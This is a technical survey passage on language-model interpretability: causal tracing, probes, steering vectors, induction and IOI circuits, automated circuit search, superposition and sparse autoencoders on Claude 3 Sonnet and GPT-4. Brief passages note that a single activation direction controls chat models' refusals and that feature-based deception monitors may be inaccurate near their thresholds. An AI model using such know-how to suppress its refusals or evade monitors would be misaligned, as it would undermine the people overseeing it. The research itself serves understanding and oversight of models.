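*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicted where edits would succeed, although ROME's successful edits had seemed to confirm that tracing located the facts. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing located there. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and near zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and the tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points.

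ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for the tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods and measures, and ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Edits may work so widely because all layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong new signal from one layer can override an old fact from another. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact.

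### What a probe costs

To train a probe on 10,000 labelled sentences, a researcher runs the model 10,000 times. The same runs provide the activations needed to train a probe at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, so a yes/no probe needs 1,600 weights and a constant, about a millionth of the model's parameter count. Doubling the width of a transformer doubles the size of the probe but roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer, because most of those weights connect one wide list of numbers to another.

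Narrow layers are easier to probe. An early layer of the image classifier Inception v3 has a few million activations, and a probe on all of them would have taken up more storage than the classifier itself, so Alain and Bengio used a random subset.

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every activation it restores. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so covering every layer and token of a ten-token prompt once takes 480 runs, and 1,000 such prompts take 480,000. Testing the MLP layers and attention heads separately adds more runs. The result is a map of where the information matters for one kind of prompt. Circuit analysis also has to establish which parts feed into which others, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. A person then has to work out what each part does and test the guess. Another behaviour may involve different parts, and another model has different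 weights. Much of the work therefore has to be repeated for each, whereas a probe's labelled sentences can be reused on any model.

Lack of access limited outside researchers' use of probes more than cost did. Probes needed a model's activations, which developers of closed models didn't provide. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT on two models. The larger one, GPT-NeoX, had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was released two years earlier.

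### A steering vector by hand

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Suppose that a layer has only two activations per token. Three polite emails produce the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three rude ones produce (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), and the steering vector is the difference between them:

v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1)

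To make the model's next email more polite, a researcher adds v to the activation h, multiplied by a chosen strength α, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

If h is (2, 3), a strength of 1 turns it into (5, 2), and a strength of 2 turns it into (8, 1).

The same vector can serve as a probe. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in v and adding the products gives scores of 8, 13 and 9 for the polite emails and 1, 2 and −3 for the rude ones, so a threshold of 5 separates them. The activation (2, 3) scores 3, on the rude side. Adding v with a strength of 1 raises its score to 13, equal to the highest polite score, and a strength of 2 raises it to 23, far above all six emails. The later layers may turn such unusual activations into garbled text, so researchers tune the strength by trial and error.

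### From weddings to refusals

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that a single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. To make GPT-2 XL write about weddings, they subtracted its activations on an empty prompt from those on the word "weddings" and added the difference to its activations as it wrote. When they did this at the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

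Steering changes the topic of a text more easily than it improves the text. A revised version of the paper also covers toxicity, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1. Steering lowered the score of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text less fluent. It lowered the score of the newer LLaMA-3, which has 8 billion parameters, from 0.114 to 0.108.

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues combined probes with steering in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, though many did no better than chance. They then shifted the activations of only the heads with the most accurate probes, in the direction associated with true answers. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, this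 raised the share of truthful answers on a benchmark of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. However, answering "I have no comment" also counts as truthful, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made the answers less helpful. They did not claim to understand what the shift did inside the model.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of work into a general programme and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Researchers use contrasting prompts to find a direction for a concept, then use that direction to monitor or change the model. They work with whole populations of neurons and don't try to explain the individual parts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for chat models to refuse requests.

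### How reliable steering proved

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that steering often carried over to new kinds of prompts but failed for several concepts after reasonable changes in wording. Some of steering's apparent success also came from biases in the examples. If the polite emails in the worked example were also longer than the rude ones, the vector might affect length as well as politeness.

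*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a researcher can check for before steering. The two groups of activations may be poorly separated, or the individual differences that make up the vector may point in different directions. Cosine similarity measures how well the directions agree, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Pairing the emails in order gives differences of (2, −1), (3, −2) and (4, 0), whose average similarity to v is 0.97, so steering should work well in this example, though real concepts often produce less consistent differences.

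*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, have distinct directions. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction may therefore be enough to control how often a model refuses, even though it doesn't fully describe how the model represents refusal.

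## Circuits in transformers, from two layers to 70 billion parameters (2021–2023)

Transformers are designed so differently from InceptionV1 that researchers had to start again to explain how language models compute their answers. They began with networks far smaller than those in use.

### Two layers and no neurons

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an MLP. The Anthropic team left MLPs out partly because it had made much less progress in understanding them.

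An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each token by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and the sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at token i. Queries and keys therefore settle where information comes from, and values settle what moves.

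Elhage and colleagues could turn the weights of a one-layer model into tables that show how each pairing of the current token with an earlier one changes the score of every possible next token. They compared this to fully understanding how a large database works without being able to keep all its contents in mind.

With two layers, a head can also use what an earlier head wrote. In the two-layer model that the team took apart, this served almost entirely to build what they called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose that a text begins with these tokens:

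Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D

The model predicts "urs" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at "urs" now also records that "D" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "D". It matches keys that record a preceding "D", so most of the weight goes to "urs".
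3. The head copies "urs" from there and raises its score as the next token.

After the model adds "urs" to the text, the same steps produce "ley". A single layer can't do this, because a key computed from "urs" alone contains no information about the token before it.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also fit the account, since the matrices that compare queries with keys tend to match a token with itself, and those that process values tend to raise a token's own score.

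### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They couldn't identify the circuit from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by what it does with repeated random tokens. Every model with more than one layer had induction heads by this definition.

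Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. They proposed that these heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

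"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents its strongest evidence for the smallest models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLP layers also reduced it, but the paper treats this as only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning. The full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, were not tested this way. By the paper's estimate, the computation needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model with a thousand times the parameters has about ten times as many heads, and each run takes a thousand times as much computation, so the full set takes 10,000 times as much.

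For large models, the remaining evidence was mostly the coincidence in timing, plus a few chosen examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copies random sequences and also gives weight to the matching word when the text moves between English, French and German. This makes the proposal plausible, but a larger model has room for other combinations of heads, which could form in the same period of training and contribute more to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called this the most compelling alternative.

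### One sentence in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, on a task that occurs in such text. The model has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable.

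To find the responsible heads, they used activation patching. They paired each prompt with a copy containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no obvious answer. They ran the model on both and stored the activations. Then they ran the original prompt again and replaced one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. A drop in the score difference meant that the head had carried information the model needed. (Causal tracing goes the other way, from a good run into a spoiled one.)

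A drop doesn't show whether a head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which passes the replaced output only to a chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their original values. They started with the final scores as the destination, found the heads that directly affect those scores, made those heads the new destination, and worked backwards.

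At the last word of the prompt, three "name mover" heads give most of their attention to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They pass over "John" because four heads in earlier layers, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), take information from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. That information comes from duplicate-token heads, which connect the second "John" to the first, and from induction heads, which are fed by previous-token heads and also detect the repetition. The information is mainly the position of the first "John", like a pointer in a computer program, and much less the name itself.

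Another two heads lower the right answer's score, perhaps because hedging limits the penalty when the model is wrong. Surprisingly, when the team disabled all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads to the circuit as backups. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this behavior. A researcher who patches one head at a time can miss parts that matter only when others are disabled.

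The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the team ran the circuit C without the model's other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name prompts. Writing F for the average score difference and M for the whole model, they applied three tests:

- **Faithfulness.** C should do about as well as M. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score difference.
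- **Completeness.** C and M should still agree after losing the same set of heads K, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the size of the original 3.56.
- **Minimality.** Every head should make a difference, at least once some others are gone. All of them did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

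Faithfulness was a weak test. A simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads had a gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but did worse on completeness. The 87% covers only attention heads. The team left the MLP layers running throughout, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first one, but what they contribute remained unexplained.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model detects repeated names, an extra mention of Mary should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

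In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the names. GPT-2 small remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task in that model seven years after its release.

### Automating the search

In GPT-2 small, each attention head can connect to any head in a later layer, which makes 9,504 possible connections. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers of 64 heads and about 13 million possible connections between heads, not counting its MLP layers.

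In 2023 Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the GPT-2 circuit, and several colleagues automated the search for circuits with a method called ACDC. The program goes through the connections between a model's parts and replaces what passes along each one, either with zeros or with activations from an altered prompt. It compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after, and deletes the connection if they barely change. This saves researchers much of the work of finding a circuit, but they still have to work out what the remaining parts do. ACDC also has to run the model for every connection it tests.

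Attribution patching cuts the computing cost by estimating the effect of each patch without carrying it out. If a is an activation on the original prompt, a′ the same activation on the altered prompt and L the score of interest, then

change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The derivative ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with the activation a. If a patch would move an activation from 2 to 5 and the derivative is 0.4, the estimated change in L is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all activations at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass per prompt pair are enough to estimate the effect of every patch.

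The formula assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations, but often it doesn't. For example, if a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change in its query has no visible effect, while a large one could shift that weight entirely to other tokens. A later variant uses derivatives from several points between a and a′, which takes more computation.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

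In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the manual methods to Chinchilla, which has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They had full access to the model because they worked at Google DeepMind.

Lieberum and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. When the models had to choose the letter of the right answer, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the full model scored 68%. The 7-billion version scored 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answers' texts instead of their letters, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. The researchers studied only this matching step in the full model, on six topics where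 it did well, and did not try to explain how it finds the right answer.

The researchers could calculate each part's direct contribution to the scores of A, B, C and D from an ordinary run, because the final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added. Of the 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers made up 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then took the activations of these 45 parts from a question with a different right answer and patched them in together. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new answer.

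The team sorted the attention heads by which tokens they attend to. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output. Others attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer, others attend evenly to all four, and others seem to amplify a result already in the residual stream. The team then traced backwards and found "content gatherer" heads, which bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

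Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for some of their results. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched individually, and almost every part had a negative effect when the right answer was B.

They then asked what information the correct letter heads use. For each head, they collected the queries at the end of the prompt and the keys at the four labels, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions along which these varied most. Three directions captured 65 to 80% of the variation. Attention computed from these three directions alone moved the model's answer from one prompt to another as well as attention computed from the full queries and keys. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points equally far apart from one another need three dimensions, so the heads apparently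 use just enough space to tell four labels apart, though this doesn't yet show what the directions represent.

The researchers guessed that the three directions mean "first item in the list", "second item" and so on, in which case they should also work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the prompt's introduction made no significant difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The directions therefore combine a general idea of list position with something specific to the letters A to D. The team wrote a short program to describe a correct letter head, but warned that its variable names were only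 approximately right. The program can't be used to predict what the head would do with labels like 1, 2, C and D.

Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote in an informal summary that the team had met no fundamental obstacle at this scale, although the computing infrastructure was painful to set up and the manual analysis took many months. He thought the result mildly supported working on small models, because he guessed that circuits are about equally messy at every size and experiments on small models are much faster.

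The study is good evidence that the basic tools run on a model of 70 billion parameters and can pick out the parts that matter. That was a large advance in the size of model researchers could study. But the study covered only one step of one kind of question, and the researchers traced that step mostly at its final stage. Their explanation also partly failed when the labels changed, so by Sharkey and colleagues' standard of prediction, they had located the mechanism better than they understood it.

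### Cheaper circuits, smaller models

Later methods mostly aim to reduce the computation needed for the search. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace patching with CircuitLasso, which records activations in ordinary runs and uses a form of linear regression to predict each part's activation from those of earlier parts. A penalty on the regression's weights removes weak connections. They designed the method for features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Testing every connection between such features by patching would take far too much computation.

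On 17 test cases, mostly small transformers whose circuits are known in advance, CircuitLasso made about as many errors per circuit as the best version of attribution patching (3.16 against 2.98) and took a third of the time. But it relies on regression, which detects correlations that may not be causal. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and attribute it to biases in the training data.

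The largest model Yin and colleagues used was Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion parameters, in which they looked for features that a classifier was using to guess people's professions from their gender. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a patching method, but this experiment covered the features of only one layer. They traced a circuit through several layers only in GPT-2 small. They also cite the use of Edge Pruning, a 2024 method that learns which connections to keep, on CodeLlama-13B. Gemma-2-9B and CodeLlama-13B are both much smaller than Chinchilla. In 2025, researchers used attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt instead of a whole task, on production models.

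## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (2022–2024)

The circuits found in transformers by 2023 left most of the MLP layers' work unexplained, partly because many MLP neurons are polysemantic. In 2022, a team at Anthropic and Harvard showed in very small networks how neurons can come to mix several meanings. Over the next two years, Anthropic and OpenAI applied a method based on this idea to their own large models.

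### Three features in two dimensions

The idea is superposition, which Olah and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 for a vision network. If all features had directions at right angles to one another, a layer with two neurons could store only two of them. With superposition it can store more, but they sometimes interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give an example with three features, whose directions could be

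p = (1, 0)
q = (−0.5, 0.87)
r = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions each have a length of 1 and lie 120° apart. The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero.

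Suppose that only p is active, with a value of 2. The activation is (2, 0), and the sums for the three features are 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0, the correct values. If q is also active, with a value of 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The result for p is now too low, and the result for q is 0 even though q is active. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is active.

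How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each active on half of all inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together half the time and the code is useless. If each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. Most properties of text are rare. For example, few sentences mention Paris, and fewer mention both Paris and a syntax error.

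### Networks that learn to overlap features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their network compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter list and then tried to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimized the squared error for each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned to it.

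With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU step never stored more than two, because it could not remove the interference between features.

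The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could in principle represent millions of features.

The experiment showed that superposition can occur. But Elhage and colleagues had chosen the features and made them rare, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs in real networks either, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other produce two polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at 45° to the neurons. Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how far superposition explains real networks.

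### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a layer does store features this way, a researcher has to recover the features from the activations without knowing their directions, or even how many there are. Even if the directions were known, an activation wouldn't determine the features' values. In the example above, p, q and r add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (1.5, 0.87) could come from values of 2, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 1, or infinitely many other combinations.

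Sparsity, the assumption that few features are active at a time, makes it possible to choose between the two combinations. The values 2, 1 and 0 add up to 3, while 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6. A method that penalizes large totals therefore picks the first combination, which has only two active features and is more likely to be right if features are rarely active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the directions and the values together. For an activation x, its encoder calculates a value for each entry i in a long list, the dictionary:

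fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these values:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The list dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, favours small totals, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying by the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty with tiny values and very long directions.

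Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels. A researcher runs the model on ordinary text, trains the SAE on the recorded activations, and then looks at which texts activate each feature. This can reveal properties nobody thought to look for.

The penalty also makes feature values too small, a side effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true value is 2, its direction has length 1 and λ is 0.4, the best value for the SAE is 1.8, since the lower penalty outweighs the small error. The encoder also only quickly approximates the sparsest combination of features, because finding it exactly takes too much computation in a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw an advantage in a weak encoder, because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself can't use.

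### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had first tried to train language models without superposition, so that there would be no overlapping features to separate. Even when they forced a layer to activate only one neuron at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic. The researchers explained this with an example of one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to either of the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

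Bricken and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer transformer and then analyzed it. It had 512 MLP neurons, about a twentieth as many neurons as InceptionV1. One of them responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and closely studied one with 4,096 features.

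Some of its features responded to text in Arabic script and others to DNA sequences. The researchers concluded that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features together explained a non-trivial part of what the layer did. More training data made the features seem sharper. Some dictionary entries stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset these "dead" entries to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. They found no single reliable measure of whether an SAE had worked.

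The study was good evidence that an SAE can find clearer units than neurons, but only in a model with one layer. GPT-4 had been on the market for seven months, and researchers didn't know whether the method would take too much compute on models that large, or whether large models work in some way that it can't capture. A single layer also leaves little room for abstraction. Many of the features just predicted a type of word, such as biology nouns after "the" in a text about biology.

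### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, which had been released 11 weeks earlier. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size.

They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of earlier layers, so a feature that several of them produce jointly can be found in one place.

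The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. Amodei's figure of "over 30 million" features for this model matches the largest dictionary's full size, including dead features.

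The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. To find the best balance between the two, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs and fitted scaling laws to the results. At the best balance for each amount of compute, the training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. These laws made large runs less risky, but they predict only the training loss, which the team used as a stand-in for interpretability.

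Many of the features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, as well as to divisions by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. Most features in a random sample from the smallest dictionary didn't closely match any neuron in an earlier layer. For 82% of them, no such neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

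To test whether features affect the output, the team held some of them at fixed values while the model ran. This works much like a steering vector, except that the direction comes from the dictionary. When the bridge feature was held at 10 times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A high value for the code-error feature made the model report an error in a correct program, and a strongly negative value made it give a faulty program's output as if the fault weren't there.

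These experiments show that the directions can change what the model writes in ways that match their labels, but not that the model normally uses the features this way, because 10 times the maximum is far outside the usual range. In another test that avoided this problem, the team gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The two features that contributed most to the model predicting "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This is better evidence of the features' normal role, but it comes from a single example.

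### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To search for a borough's feature, they gave the model the borough's name, took the five features that responded most strongly and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that borough.

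They repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones often didn't. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live features.

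The team trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether features for rare concepts were missing because Claude represents those concepts less distinctly or because the SAEs saw them too seldom. The reconstruction may still contain the information for a concept that lacks its own feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

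It is also unclear what would count as a complete list of features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. If features keep splitting like this, the number of features in a model depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and estimates of the share that researchers have found are less meaningful than they look.

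### GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4, then 15 months old. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on 40 billion tokens. They call the entries latents to avoid assuming that each is a real feature of the model. The SAE took its input from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. It processed texts of only 64 tokens, which may be too short for some of GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

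A rule called TopK replaced the L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest latents and sets all others to zero. If k is 2, encoder outputs of 5, 3 and 1 become 5, 3 and 0. Training then only has to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers can choose the sparsity directly, and the L1 penalty no longer shrinks the latents' values. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is.

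Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in some tests without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that makes dead latents model the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's, although it was half the size.

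The OpenAI team also fitted scaling laws. Their formula gives the reconstruction error for n latents, k of them active, as a share of the variance in GPT-4's activations. For k = 128 it comes to roughly

error = 0.18 + 2.1 × n^(−0.22)

With 16 million latents the error is about 0.23, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.18. An extrapolation that far may well be wrong, but Gao and colleagues found that their formulas fit much better with a constant remainder. They suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't represent. If so, a larger dictionary alone won't fully explain the activations.

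Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, which matters more for whether interpretability can keep pace. With k held constant, SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly than it did for smaller models.

### What the reconstruction loses

A small reconstruction error can still matter a lot if it affects something later layers depend on. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. The predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

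The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the output, so even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold loss of training compute undoes more than half of the estimated 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The SAE causes an equivalent loss by replacing the activations at a single point in the network.

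The comparison is based on predictions of ordinary text and doesn't show which abilities suffer. SAEs tend to miss rare, specific knowledge, which may be what distinguishes a frontier model from a weaker one.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Zimmermann and colleagues had already found with image networks that such examples are little help in understanding the rest of a unit's range, and the same problem affects SAE features. Templeton and colleagues picked four features with clear meanings and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each label matched about 1,000 texts that activated the feature. The labels fit well at high activations but less well as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

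Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations influence the model most and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is reasonable for steering, but weak activations would matter more for a monitor meant to raise an alarm whenever a model considers deceiving someone. The monitor needs an activation threshold, and the feature's label may be inaccurate near that threshold.

A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers all of those cases, so it scores well on a common automatic test, even though the feature ignores most other uses of the word. They expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, because the features are more specific. Checking for it properly means testing each label on many texts that don't activate the feature, which was too expensive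 with GPT-4 as the judge.

When the OpenAI team looked at random activating texts instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction didn't fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's summary of the study, adds that many features activate with no clear pattern. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

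### How much was still missing

In less than a year, the method had gone from a one-layer model to two commercial ones, but the study of each commercial model covered only one point in the network. A list of features at that point doesn't show how earlier layers compute them or how later layers use them. Templeton and colleagues also expected some features to be spread over several layers, including later layers that an SAE in the middle of the network doesn't cover. They had no solution for superposition in attention heads.

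Nobody knew how many features the autoencoders had missed. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than existed, even in the one layer they studied. OpenAI wrote that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. If the total for Claude 3 Sonnet is one billion, the 12 million live features found there are about 1% of it.

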